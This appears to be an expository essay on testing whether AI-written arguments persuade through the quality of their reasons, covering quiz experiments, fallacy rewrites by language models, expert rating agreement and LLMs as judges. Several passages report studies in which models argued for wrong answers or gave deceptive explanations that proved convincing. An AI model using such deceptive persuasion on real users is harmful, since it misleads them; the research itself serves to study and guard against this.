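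| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone scored 70.2%.

People were about 43 percentage points more likely to choose the answer Claude argued for when that answer was right than when it was wrong. Most of that gap comes from the roughly 70% of people who would have chosen the right answer anyway, not from persuasion. Compared with accuracy on the solo quiz, accuracy was 12.2 points higher when Claude argued for the right answer and 15.1 points lower when it argued for a wrong one, so Claude seems to have been slightly less persuasive when it was right.

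But there were fewer wrong answers to correct than right answers to overturn. Claude's truthful arguments removed 12.2 of a possible 29.8 points of error, or 41%. Its deceptive ones removed 15.1 of a possible 70.2 points of accuracy, or 22%. By this measure, truthful arguments had a clear advantage. These proportions are closer to what Jones and colleagues measured, since their study counted only people who disagreed with the adviser. The proportions have the same weakness, though, because some of the people who were hard to mislead already knew the answer.

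The quiz also gives some evidence that people scrutinize an unreliable adviser more closely. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by 1.6 points with each question, while its success with right answers fell by 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. If these estimates are accurate, the truth advantage grew by about 10 points between the first question and the last. The finding is exploratory, though, and the wrong answers may have made people suspicious of Claude without making them examine its reasons.

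### Arguments for and against common sense

People should need little help to recognise a bad argument about an everyday question. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for and against one right and one wrong answer to each of 100 commonsense questions. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o's case against "bedroom", the right answer, was that many people share a bedroom.

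People rated each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5. The table shows the average difference between these ratings and those from an earlier study without arguments, across the two sets of questions.

| Answer | After an argument for it | After an argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | −0.35 | −1.24 |
| Wrong | +0.46 | −0.47 |

Readers rated right answers as less plausible when they came with a supporting argument. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers took a defence of something obvious as a hint that it was open to doubt. The difference could also come from the raters, because different people rated the answers without arguments. If the people who saw arguments were a little less careful, their ratings would move towards the middle of the scale, lower for right answers and higher for wrong ones.

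Comparing the two columns avoids this problem, because both come from the new ratings. The direction of the argument made a difference of 0.89 points for right answers and 0.93 for wrong ones. GPT-4o's arguments therefore had about as much influence when they opposed common sense as when they agreed with it, although nobody rated the quality of the arguments.

### Right answers with bad arguments

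None of these experiments is a strict strong–weak test, because changing whether the adviser is right also changes the position it argues for. Advisers that argue for day 9 and day 5 differ in their conclusions as well as their reasons, and one conclusion may seem more natural than the other. Jones and colleagues found that the truth was at a disadvantage on whether 0.999… equals 1. The two are equal, but that claim sounds wrong and is hard to defend.

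Advisers in Experiment 4 sometimes made false statements while defending the right answer. Humans did this in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the right answer, and GPT-5 did it in only 5%. One person said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". GPT-5 often exaggerated how tall Mount Everest would be if Earth were the size of a billiard ball.

People may not judge an AI's argument separately from its answer. According to *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), whether an AI's answer was correct affected how people rated its explanation more than the type of explanation did.

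Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, came closest to separating the two. They had 1,192 people rate either headlines or trivia statements. About half saw honest and deceptive explanations written by GPT-3, and the rest saw only a verdict of true or false. The researchers chose the explanations so that about half of each kind were logically valid. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones overall, but less credible when the conclusion did not follow. However, each statement had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid ones were about different statements, which could account for some of the difference.

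### Crossing the answer with the argument

A better design would give every answer both a good argument and a bad one. The sourdough puzzle cannot do this, because no sound argument leads to day 5. The researcher needs factual questions on which real evidence sometimes supports the wrong answer, such as whether Rome or New York is farther north. She also needs a looser standard that counts an argument as sound if its claims are true and make the answer more probable.

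| Answer | Sound argument | Unsound argument |
|---|---|---|
| Rome (correct) | Rome is about as far north as Chicago, which is north of New York. | Rome is north of Naples, which is north of Sicily. |
| New York (incorrect) | New York has much colder winters than Rome, and places farther north are usually colder. | New York is north of Washington, which is north of Miami. |

Every claim in the table is true, so accuracy stays constant. The unsound arguments fail because they compare each city only with places in its own country. Each row contains a strict strong–weak test. Suppose the arguments raise confidence in the answer by these invented amounts, in percentage points:

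| Answer | Sound argument | Unsound argument | Strong–weak difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| New York | 22 | 4 | 18 |

If an adviser gave only sound arguments for right answers and unsound ones for wrong answers, a researcher would see only the figures of 30 and 4 and report a truth advantage of 26 points. The full table shows that 18 of those points come from the soundness of the argument and 8 from the correctness of the answer.

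The 8 points need careful interpretation, because Chicago's latitude is stronger evidence than cold winters. Raters would have to match the sound arguments for strength before anyone compared the two rows. A third message that only states the answer, like the hints in Experiment 3, would show how believable each city is as an answer without an argument. The researcher would also need dozens of questions, since people may have odd ideas about any particular pair of cities.

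The same design could retest the failed prediction about unreliable advisers. Before the question about Rome, the adviser would be right four times with some people and wrong twice with others, and everyone would get feedback. If mistakes make people think harder, the strong–weak difference should be larger in both rows for those who saw the mistakes. If mistakes only make people trust the adviser less, all four kinds of message should lose a similar amount of their effect.

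## Fallacious arguments rewritten by AI

Another way to produce the weak version of a message is to build a fallacy into it. A fallacy is an error of reasoning that can pass for a good argument. A circular argument, for example, offers its own conclusion as a reason: "The city should lower the limit, because a lower limit is what the city ought to have." An ad hominem argument attacks a person instead of answering her argument: "Ignore Councillor Brandt's doubts about the limit. She owns a garage that repairs crashed cars."

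The circular argument gives no support for its conclusion, no matter who makes it, but the remark about Brandt is fallacious only in some contexts. If she asked residents to take her word that the limit would not prevent crashes, her garage is a fair reason to hesitate. If she showed them ten years of crash records, they should look at those instead.

### A ready-made flaw that depends on context

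Fallacies, such as circular arguments, are useful to experimenters because they can be identified without measuring how readers react. A researcher can label a message weak before anyone reads it, which avoids the circularity of defining an argument's strength by readers' reactions in a pretest. She can also keep the position, topic and length the same in the weak and strong versions.

Readers supply their own context, which complicates tests that use fallacious arguments. One argument in a collection of textbook fallacies is that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. This is an ad populum argument, which treats popularity as proof. But people who buy ferrets presumably know something about pets, so their growing number is weak evidence for the conclusion. A reader who finds the argument slightly persuasive may be judging it sensibly, but an experimenter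 would count that as a failure to notice the fallacy.

Ordinary people judge the same kind of argument differently depending on the context. In *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated*, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2015) note that people tend to accept "you do it too" as a reply in everyday conversation but find it unreasonable in a scientific discussion. They also regard a parent's threat of sanctions at the breakfast table as legitimate, although threatening an opponent in a debate is a fallacy.

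Their own experiment tested the effect of wording. They asked 93 Dutch secondary school students to rate the last line of short dialogues from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one dialogue, an employee who has just been refused a promotion threatens his employer by mentioning the employer's dubious tax returns. Threats like this averaged 2.81. Threats presented as friendly advice averaged 4.39. In one of these, a stage manager advises an actress to wear a dress she hates because finding another lead would be a nuisance. Sound arguments averaged 5.17 or 5.74, depending on the type. A second experiment, with 128 older students and new dialogues, produced the same ranking.

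Van Eemeren and colleagues conclude that a fallacy seems less unreasonable when it imitates a sound argument. That is plausible, but the stage manager might only be describing what will happen. Because the line is ambiguous, a rating near the middle is fair.

### Adding emotion and keeping the fallacy

In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models make fallacious arguments more emotional without changing the faulty reasoning. They started with 200 short arguments from online teaching materials, 40 for each of five fallacies. The fallacies were circular claims, ad hominem arguments, ad populum arguments, faulty generalisations (which judge a whole group by one or a few cases) and false causality (which assumes a cause without evidence, often because one event followed another).

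Four models then produced 800 rewrites. Some replaced neutral words with loaded ones. Others added a sentence with a personal story or a vivid image, such as ferrets darting playfully around the room.

In a preliminary check on eight models, student annotators judged that 89% of the rewrites they read kept the original reasoning. However, in 74% of cases they identified either no emotion or one other than the one intended. The main experiment is therefore better evidence about emotional wording in general than about fear or joy in particular.

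Three people rated each argument. All raters were native English speakers with some higher education who had practised on a short quiz about fallacies. They rated how convincing each argument was from 1 to 5, labelled it with one of the five fallacies or "none", and reported the emotion they felt most strongly.

By majority label, readers called about 91% of the original arguments fallacious and about 86% of the AI rewrites. Every argument contained a fallacy, so these percentages are also the readers' accuracy. Accuracy fell by 5 percentage points, or 5.5% of the starting figure. With 200 originals and 800 rewrites, the margin of error is nearly as large as the fall.

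Readers had more difficulty naming the fallacy. Chen and colleagues measured this with F1, a score that combines two proportions. Suppose that 40 arguments are circular, and that readers call 25 arguments circular and are right about 20 of them. Their precision, the share of their "circular" labels that are correct, is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8. Their recall, the share of the circular arguments that they found, is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. Then

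F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.62.

The average score across the labels, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.563 for the originals to about 0.48 for the rewrites, a relative drop of 14.5%.

| Version | F1 for naming the fallacy | Convincingness (standard deviations from the average) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.031 |
| Vivid image added | 0.505 | 0.012 |
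| Loaded words | 0.473 | −0.072 |
| Personal story added | 0.468 | 0.096 |

A lower F1 does not always mean that readers missed the flaw. Someone who calls a case of false causality a faulty generalisation has noticed a flaw but still lowers the score. The rewriting may also have changed the correct answer. One original argues that paranormal activity is real because the speaker has experienced what can only be described as paranormal activity, which assumes the conclusion. A model added a story about friends collecting "compelling evidence" in a haunted hotel, so a reader could reasonably call the rewritten argument a generalisation from one visit.

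The fall from 91% to 86% is also hard to interpret without sound arguments for comparison, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge when discussing their convincingness ratings. Emotional wording may have made readers worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, or only less inclined to call anything fallacious. If, for example, it had also reduced the share of sound arguments that readers wrongly called fallacious from 40% to 30%, the gap between fallacious and sound arguments would have grown from 51 points to 56, and readers would have become slightly better at distinguishing them.

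### A small rise in convincingness

On average, the rewrites were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. Readers gave the lowest possible rating 59% of the time, and the average rating was 1.67 out of 5. Textbook fallacies are meant to be easy to recognise, so this result is weak evidence of how emotional wording would affect subtler fallacies.

When readers saw no fallacy in an argument, they rated it about 0.9 standard deviations above average. Arguments they labelled circular, the most convincing of the five categories, were only 0.11 above average. This may explain why the overall rise was so small. If missing a fallacy raises a rating by roughly one standard deviation, and emotional wording makes readers miss 5% more fallacies, the average should rise by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to the actual rise of 0.04.

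The calculation assumes that missing the fallacy caused the higher rating. The rating could also have affected whether readers reported a fallacy, because they rated how convincing the argument was before answering the question about fallacies. A reader who had just given an argument 4 out of 5 might not want to call it fallacious.

In the table, loaded words and personal stories reduced F1 by nearly the same amount, but only the stories clearly raised convincingness. Arguments with loaded words scored slightly lower than the originals. Perhaps readers found words like "heartbreakingly" irritating even when they could not identify the fallacy.

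*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* also found that emotion had a limited effect. It used English and German arguments, many from parliamentary debates. When a model changed the emotional wording, readers' judgement of which of two arguments was more convincing stayed the same in over half of cases. When judgements did change, the more emotional wording usually helped.

### Spotting a flaw, marking it down and being moved

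Chen and colleagues measured whether readers spotted the fallacy and how highly they rated the argument. They did not ask for readers' opinions of ferrets before and after reading, so the study does not show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

A resident may notice that an argument for the speed limit is circular and still come to favour the limit more, because the message reminded her of a near miss outside her house. Noticing a flaw and rating the argument lower are signs of what Fischer and Ravizza call receptivity, but the strong–weak difference measures only how much people's attitudes change.

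Some evidence suggests that people can rate an argument lower without being able to say what is wrong with it. Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, studied the straw man fallacy, in which someone distorts an opponent's claim and attacks the distorted version. In one exchange, the first speaker says that a country should do more for refugees fleeing war, and the second replies that it cannot let in "anyone and everyone" without checks. Twenty left-leaning participants rated the quality of replies from 1 to 10. Straw man replies scored 0.85 points lower than other replies (95% interval 0.27 to 1.43). But when an interviewer asked participants to explain their ratings, they mentioned the distortion less than half the time.

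The interviewer never asked about it directly, so some may have noticed it and given a different explanation. The straw man replies also covered different issues from the others, which could account for part of the 0.85 points.

Teenagers in earlier Dutch research on reasonableness had a similar difficulty. In more than twenty experiments, people almost always rated fallacious moves as less reasonable than sound ones. But when the researchers asked participants aged 15 to 17 to explain their ratings in writing, many left the question blank. A reader who cannot name a fallacy may therefore still be responding to it, so a fall in F1 could exaggerate how much emotional wording keeps readers from judging a bad argument as weak.

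### The standards untrained readers use

Adults do better when someone interviews them. For *Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments*, Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017) interviewed 108 people with no training in argumentation, most of them visitors to a public library. The participants imagined that they were applying to write speeches for a government minister. They tried to think of a strong and a weak argument for one claim, ranked a set of arguments for another, and explained their choices.

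Participants' explanations had much in common with argumentation textbooks. All 24 people who judged arguments from authority considered whether the source was an expert, and 22 considered whether it was trustworthy. One participant rejected famous footballers' support for nuclear power because they were known for football. Of the 20 people who judged arguments from cause to effect, 19 asked whether the cause was enough to produce the effect. But only 9 of the 20 who judged arguments from examples mentioned the number of examples, which matters most for spotting a faulty generalisation.

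The interviews show that people have these standards, but not that they apply them unprompted. Participants knew they would have to defend their ranking, whereas students in the Dutch exam experiments, who did not have to defend anything, often overlooked flaws in the evidence.

The experiment by Hoeken and colleagues on claims about desirable consequences is closer to a test of persuasion. Some supporting arguments met the standards for their type, and others violated one of them. Participants rated how far they accepted the claim. Because the claim stayed the same, a gap in acceptance is a difference between strong and weak arguments. Most of the violations lowered acceptance, but not all.

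According to Schellens and colleagues, people accepted claims less when the authority was untrustworthy or out of date, when an analogy compared cases that were not really alike, and when a promised effect was undesirable. An authority's lack of expertise did not reliably lower acceptance across this experiment and a later one. This is surprising, because everyone interviewed about authorities had mentioned expertise. Schellens and colleagues suggest that the experiments may have made the difference in expertise too subtle. Alternatively, people may endorse expertise as a standard when they have to justify a ranking but forget it when they are only deciding whether to agree.

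### Harsher standards for unwelcome conclusions

People also hold arguments they disagree with to a higher standard. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them and judged them weaker.

More recent experiments compare the size of this effect with that of argument quality. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, describes three experiments by the psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann. Good arguments for political claims offered statistics or causal explanations, while bad ones used circular reasoning or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. In the first experiment, readers rated the good arguments more highly, but their agreement with the claim affected their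 ratings about three times as much as argument quality did.

Some of this may be reasonable, because a person who thinks a premise is false should think less of an argument that relies on it. But disagreement about premises cannot explain one result from the third experiment. Deans-Browne and Singmann wrote arguments that gave evidence both for and against their claim. The left-wing and right-wing versions contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning readers each preferred the version that matched their politics.

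Disliking the conclusion, like seeing an AI label, can lower people's ratings of strong and weak arguments by the same amount, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The difference changes only if people look more carefully for flaws in arguments they dislike, or dismiss those arguments without reading closely enough to find any.

The straw man experiment found little sign of either. Participants rated left-wing replies 3.66 points higher than right-wing ones, a much larger difference than the 0.85 points between replies with and without the straw man. But they were not significantly more likely to mention the distortion in right-wing replies. The straw man lowered ratings by 1.08 points in left-wing replies and 0.62 points in right-wing ones. The drop should have been larger for right-wing replies if participants had been looking harder for flaws in them. However, right-wing replies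 already scored so low that a fallacy had less room to lower them further, and twenty participants are too few to settle the question.

An experiment with AI arguments should therefore include people on both sides of the issue and report the strong–weak difference for each side. Otherwise, if a model mostly defends what its readers already believe, those beliefs might make it appear to persuade through reasons when it doesn't, or appear not to when it does.

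### Changing beliefs with valid and invalid explanations

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry et al., 2025) measured changes in belief, which Nahar and colleagues' experiment with fallacious comments did not. For each of 20 statements, participants rated how true it was, saw the AI's verdict and could then revise their rating.

The explanations in this case were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if everything in them were true. In one example, the AI says that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, really did announce an "Abort-a-Palooza", because it announced a bus tour with stops in several cities. The headline could be false even if the tour were real. People found such explanations less credible, which is some evidence that bad logic makes an AI less persuasive.

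But validity is tied to accuracy here, because a valid argument for a false conclusion needs a false premise. The valid deceptive explanations therefore all relied on a falsehood, while some of the invalid ones may have used only true statements that did not prove the point. As in the conspiracy experiments, people may have been responding to apparent reasons.

One of the paper's examples also has its labels reversed. The "honest" explanation says that an aircraft's black box is black, and the "deceptive" one says, correctly, that it is bright orange. If the experiment contained the same error, participants who believed the "deceptive" explanation were right.

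A researcher could test whether emotional wording hides fallacies by using four messages for a single position. For the speed limit, the sound message could reuse the comparison of forty streets with forty similar ones, while the fallacious one would generalise from a single street. A model would write an emotional version of each, perhaps by adding the same sentence about a child walking to school. Participants would report their support for the limit before and after reading. They would then rate the argument and say what, if anything, was wrong with it. These questions would come last so that they could not prompt participants to look for flaws.

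Suppose the plain sound message raises support by 8 percentage points and the plain fallacious one by 3. If the emotional versions raise it by 10 and 5, emotional wording has made both messages more persuasive and left the difference between them at 5 points. If they raise it by 9 and 7, the difference has shrunk to 2 points, because emotional wording has helped the fallacious message much more than the sound one. The later questions would help show whether readers stopped noticing that the evidence came from one street, or noticed and were moved anyway.

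When a fallacy depends on context, the message must also supply that context. The attack on Councillor Brandt would be a suitable weak argument only if readers first learned that she had presented crash records. Without that information, some would assume she had offered only her opinion, and they would be right to take her garage into account.

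## Arguments about contested values, where experts disagree

A circular argument is faulty whether or not the reader agrees with its conclusion, but many political arguments have no such obvious fault. People disagree about how good these arguments are because they disagree about what matters. Some of the first experiments with AI-written arguments showed that this disagreement can be large.

In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) ran five experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The first two took place in autumn 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Participants described their position on a political issue they cared deeply about. In the early experiments, GPT-3 then wrote four one-sentence arguments for that position and four against it. For someone who wanted Congress to address healthcare costs, one argument in favour was that these costs burden many Americans, and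 one against was that some solutions might be unpopular with voters.

In the second experiment, participants rated the strength and factual accuracy of all eight arguments. They did the same for an issue they followed but had no strong opinion about. The table shows how much higher they rated arguments for their own side.

| Rating | Issue they cared deeply about | Issue they felt less strongly about |
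|---|---|---|
| Strength (1–7) | 2.69 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy (1–4) | 1.22 | 0.18 |

On the issues people cared about, the gap covered 45% of the strength scale and 41% of the accuracy scale. Readers' agreement with the conclusion probably influenced both ratings. The accuracy of the claim that some reforms might be unpopular with voters, for example, does not depend on the reader's side.

Bias may not explain the whole gap, though. The arguments for and against were different texts, and people may adopt positions with better arguments. GPT-3 could also have written weak counterarguments, but a further test makes this less likely. Velez and Liu asked 200 other people to compare GPT-3's arguments with ones from Kialo, a website where volunteers write and edit debates. Raters preferred GPT-3's counterarguments about half the time and its supporting arguments 40% of the time.

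Arguments against people's own side can also change their minds. In the third experiment, one civil paragraph from GPT-3.5 lowered participants' agreement with their own position by 0.51 on a seven-point scale, or about 8.5 percentage points. When the researchers had the model attack participants' views with hostility, their positions became more extreme.

Current models write much better arguments than GPT-3 did, but raters' political opinions can still affect how strong they judge an argument to be. Experts have political opinions too, so a researcher who asks them to sort arguments into strong and weak cannot assume that their ratings are unbiased.

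### One argument for a kidney market

In a legal kidney market, healthy people could sell one of their kidneys to patients who need a transplant. A simple argument for allowing this has three premises:

1. A legal market would shorten the waiting list for transplants.
2. Shorter waiting lists outweigh all the concerns about a market, such as pressure on poor people to sell.
3. The law should allow a market if its benefits outweigh the concerns about it.

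The conclusion is that the law should allow people to sell their kidneys.

This argument is logically valid, since its conclusion must be true if its premises are, but the premises could still be false. Experts can also judge whether each premise is relevant (bears on the conclusion) and whether the premises are sufficient (together give the conclusion enough support).

Validity alone is a poor measure of an argument's quality. Hoffmann and Catrambone (2023), in *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments*, repeat an example from the literature: Pierre and Marie Curie were both physicists, so Marie Curie was a physicist. The argument is valid but useless. Many good statistical arguments are not valid, because the evidence makes the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. People also use "valid" loosely to mean "good", so researchers who ask experts whether an argument is valid need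 to say which meaning they intend.

Suppose an economist and a philosopher rate the kidney argument. They agree that the conclusion follows from the premises, and both expect a market to shorten the waiting list. But the philosopher gives more weight to pressure on poor people than the economist does, so she rejects the second premise. If a researcher asks only whether the argument is strong, the economist says yes and the philosopher says no, although they disagree about just one premise.

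The disagreement would remain without that premise. If the only reason in the message for legalizing a market is that it would shorten the waiting list, the economist may find this sufficient and the philosopher may not.

In the master's thesis *Durable attitude change using active processing* (University of Waterloo, 2025), Sheen chose kidney markets as a topic partly because experts and the public disagree about them. Sheen cites surveys in which about 80% of economists and 44% of the public supported a legal market, and treats the economists' view as an expert consensus. Economists are well placed to predict how many people would sell a kidney, but their training does not equip them to judge how much weight to give to pressure on the sellers. Their agreement also does not make every argument for a legal market a good one.

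In Sheen's first study, 632 Americans either talked with GPT-3.5, which argued for a legal market, or, as a control, wrote a paragraph about their own view. The chatbot used one of four styles: utilitarian arguments about overall welfare, deontological arguments about moral duties, emotional appeals, or a story. All four raised support in the short term, and none was reliably better than the others. Support rose by 0.65 points on a nine-point scale with utilitarian arguments and 0.45 with deontological ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The chatbot groups still differed from the control group after a week, but not reliably after seven or eighteen weeks.

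This result is not a strong–weak difference of zero, because nobody had established that one style gave better reasons than another. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether welfare or duty is the better reason for a policy.

### Measuring agreement between experts

Researchers can separate disagreement about values from disagreement about reasoning by asking experts to assume the same values. They might ask both experts to assume that shorter waiting lists outweigh the other concerns, then to judge how well each argument supports a legal market.

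The invented figures below show what this could achieve. Two experts sort 20 arguments, and each calls ten strong and ten weak.

| Question | Both say strong | Both say weak | They disagree | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument strong? | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Is it strong if shorter waiting lists outweigh other concerns? | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0.8 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

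kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the experts agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. If each expert called half the arguments strong at random, both would say "strong" 25% of the time and "weak" 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.5. Agreement on 12 of the 20 arguments is 0.6, which gives a kappa of (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. Agreement on 18 is 0.9, which gives (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. With only 20 arguments, the estimate of 0.2 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.6, so a real study would need many more arguments.

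When experts often disagree about which arguments are strong, their labels are less reliable, and the measured effect of argument quality can shrink. Suppose that truly strong arguments raise support by 10 points and truly weak ones by 2, and that the experts make independent mistakes in telling them apart. If their agreement, measured by kappa, is 0.8, arguments that one expert labels strong will raise support by about 7.2 points more than those she labels weak. If kappa is 0.2, the difference will be only 3.6 points, even though readers respond just as much to quality.

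Real agreement can be even lower. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote legal arguments for each side. From each of 180 pairs of arguments, two law graduates then chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs (kappa = 0.116).

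Both arguments in a pair supported the same side, so a preference for that side does not explain the disagreement. The graduates may have weighed legal considerations differently, or many pairs may have been too close to call. They also had to guess how a judge would react, which differs from assessing the reasoning.

Assessors seem to agree more when the questions are specific. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, had five professional annotators assess 51 debates in which at least one debater was an AI. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.86 on questions about the arguments, such as whether the reasons were relevant and consistent, and 0.41 on who had won. Agreement on kidney markets would probably be lower, since these annotators had helped refine the instructions in a trial round and some of their topics were light,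 such as whether cats are better than dogs. Specific questions might still produce more agreement than a general one.

### Choosing the raters and the question

High agreement among experts is not enough to validate their ratings, since they may agree only because they share the same values. Ten economists who all care mostly about total welfare could reach a kappa of 0.9 while giving low marks to every argument about rights. One remedy is to recruit experts from both sides of the issue.

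The experts only need to agree on which argument is better, not on how good each one is. An expert who dislikes the position may rate both versions lower by the same amount. If a supporter rates two arguments for kidney markets 7 and 5 out of 10, and an opponent rates them 4 and 2, both put the first argument 2 points ahead. The researcher could use only pairs that both sides rank in the same order.

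That works less well when the two arguments appeal to different values. A supporter who cares most about welfare may prefer the argument about waiting lists, while a libertarian supporter may prefer the argument that people own their bodies. Both versions should therefore rely on the same value and differ in how well they argue from it. Requiring agreement from both sides also leaves out the arguments that are hardest to judge, which may matter most in a real debate.

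Asking experts to assume a stated value, as in the second row of the table, keeps more arguments in the study. However, a good rating does not show that the assumption is acceptable. An argument that assumes the health of poor people does not matter could still score well. Experts may also find it hard to accept a premise they find repellent, even temporarily. Researchers should report these scores as the quality of the reasoning given certain values, and collect opinions of the values separately.

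Another option is to compare how AI persuasion changes opinions with how structured deliberation changes them. In a deliberative poll, a representative group answers questions about an issue, reads balanced material, discusses it with one another and with experts, and then answers the questions again. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) reports that a project called DeliberationBench found that language models changed opinions in broadly the same direction as deliberative polls did.

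This is reassuring about where AI persuasion leads people, at least if deliberation improves their opinions. But it does little to distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. If a deliberative poll raised support for kidney markets, any message that raised support would match the poll's result, including one that relied on a celebrity's endorsement. Having people rate the arguments after deliberating would be more useful, since by then they would have heard the main objections.

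### Agreeing on faults without agreeing on merits

A deeper objection to all these methods is that no neutral standard exists for judging arguments about values. An argument about what the law should do needs a premise about what matters, and no experiment can show that shorter waiting lists matter more than pressure on the poor. People who reject the premise will think the argument fails, though those who accept it may disagree. A researcher who labels the argument strong has therefore taken a side. Averaging many experts' ratings does not solve the problem, because the average depends on who is on the panel.

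Hoffmann and Catrambone accept much of this. They discuss the economist Nicholas Stern's case for strong climate policies, which compares future costs and benefits. Critics have objected to his discount rate, and to deciding the matter by costs and benefits at all when innocent people may be harmed. Hoffmann and Catrambone think reasonable people can disagree about both objections, so neither makes the argument objectively bad.

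They reply that people who disagree about values can still agree on faults in an argument. Stern concluded that the benefits of early action far outweigh the costs of not acting. To support this, he needed to address what would happen with and without early action. Anyone who understands the conclusion can see whether either part is missing, whatever they think of cost–benefit analysis.

Hoffmann and Catrambone propose eight questions, in the order below. The faulty arguments for a kidney market are invented.

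| Question | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Is the conclusion clear? | "Kidneys should be more free." |
| Are the premises clear? | "The present system has a certain kind of issue." |
| Are the premises acceptable? | "Most people have three kidneys, so they can spare one." |
| Does a reason address each part of the conclusion? | The conclusion is that a market would be safe and fair, but every reason is about safety. |
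| Are the reasons relevant? | "Kidneys filter about 180 litres of fluid a day." |
| Are the reasons sufficient? | "One man who sold a kidney was pleased with the price." |
| Does the argument have the right structure? | It presents "dialysis is expensive" and "a market would reduce dialysis" as separate reasons, though they only work together. |
| Is it free of contradictions? | It claims that no poor people would sell, and that payments would lift many sellers out of poverty. |

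The list came mostly from practice. Hoffmann used six criteria to grade 475 arguments by student teams and found that he needed two more. In a separate laboratory study, agreement between two coders ranged from good to very good. But the coders had substantial training, and Hoffmann and Catrambone acknowledge a large grey area between objective faults and matters of opinion.

Some of the questions also depend on values. A person who believes selling organs is wrong in itself may consider waiting lists irrelevant, even if a market would shorten them. A researcher should therefore give the weak arguments faults that people with different values can recognise, such as a contradiction or a comparison with one side missing.

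For example, both versions of a message could conclude that a kidney market would save more lives than it would end. The weak version would include only an estimate of how many patients the market would save. The strong version would also include an estimate of how many sellers would die from the operation. An opponent of the market could accept that the strong version supports the conclusion better and still think kidney sales should be illegal.

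The reply therefore works for a strong–weak test, which only needs two versions that clearly differ in quality. It does not provide a full ranking of arguments, since an argument about waiting lists and one about owning one's body could both pass all eight questions. If people are more persuaded by the version without the fault, they are responding to one aspect of good reasoning. To test whether they also give each value the right weight, researchers would first have to decide what the right weight is.

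### Language models as judges of arguments

Rating thousands of AI-written arguments takes experts a long time, so researchers have tried using language models as judges. The results have been mixed.

De Wynter and Yuan describe the agreement between four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and human annotators as near chance. That summary is a little harsh, because GPT-4o's kappa reached 0.6 on whether reasons were consistent and relevant. But the models were often inconsistent. They picked the debater they had scored highest for argument strength as the winner only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for humans.

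*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on nearly 14,000 comparisons between arguments. The best, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, agreed with human judgements at a kappa of 0.493. Only one crowdworker had judged each pair, so nobody knows how well two people would have agreed, or whether 0.493 is mediocre or close to the best possible.

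Matching human ratings of political arguments may not be desirable. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four older experiments, two of which had asked people to rate arguments for and against policies. The models' ratings matched the human ones moderately at best in one experiment and weakly in the other, and some models often declined to answer. But people in those experiments tended to rate arguments in line with their party when the parties were polarised, so a model's ratings could differ from theirs because it is less partisan or because it is worse at judging arguments.

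*Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which tested 23 models on debate speeches, used a fairer benchmark. It replaced one person in each pair of human raters with a model, then compared how often the model and the remaining person agreed with how often the two people had agreed.

The most favourable recent result comes from a similar comparison in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind study. It tested Gemma 4, an openly available model with 31 billion parameters, on a set of arguments that three experts had rated. The model's correlation with each expert was between 0.45 and 0.47. The experts' correlations with one another ranged from 0.43 to 0.55, so the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves.

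The study also had the model compare 15,000 pairs of arguments from a larger IBM dataset, each in both orders. When the model picked the same argument both times, that argument had the higher human score in 80% of cases. This rose to 95% for pairs with a large gap in human scores and fell to 57%, close to guessing, for pairs with a small gap. The human scores are a limited standard because they measure perceived strength. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (2025) explains that each score is the share of 15 to 17 crowdworkers who considered the argument adequate for a debate speech.

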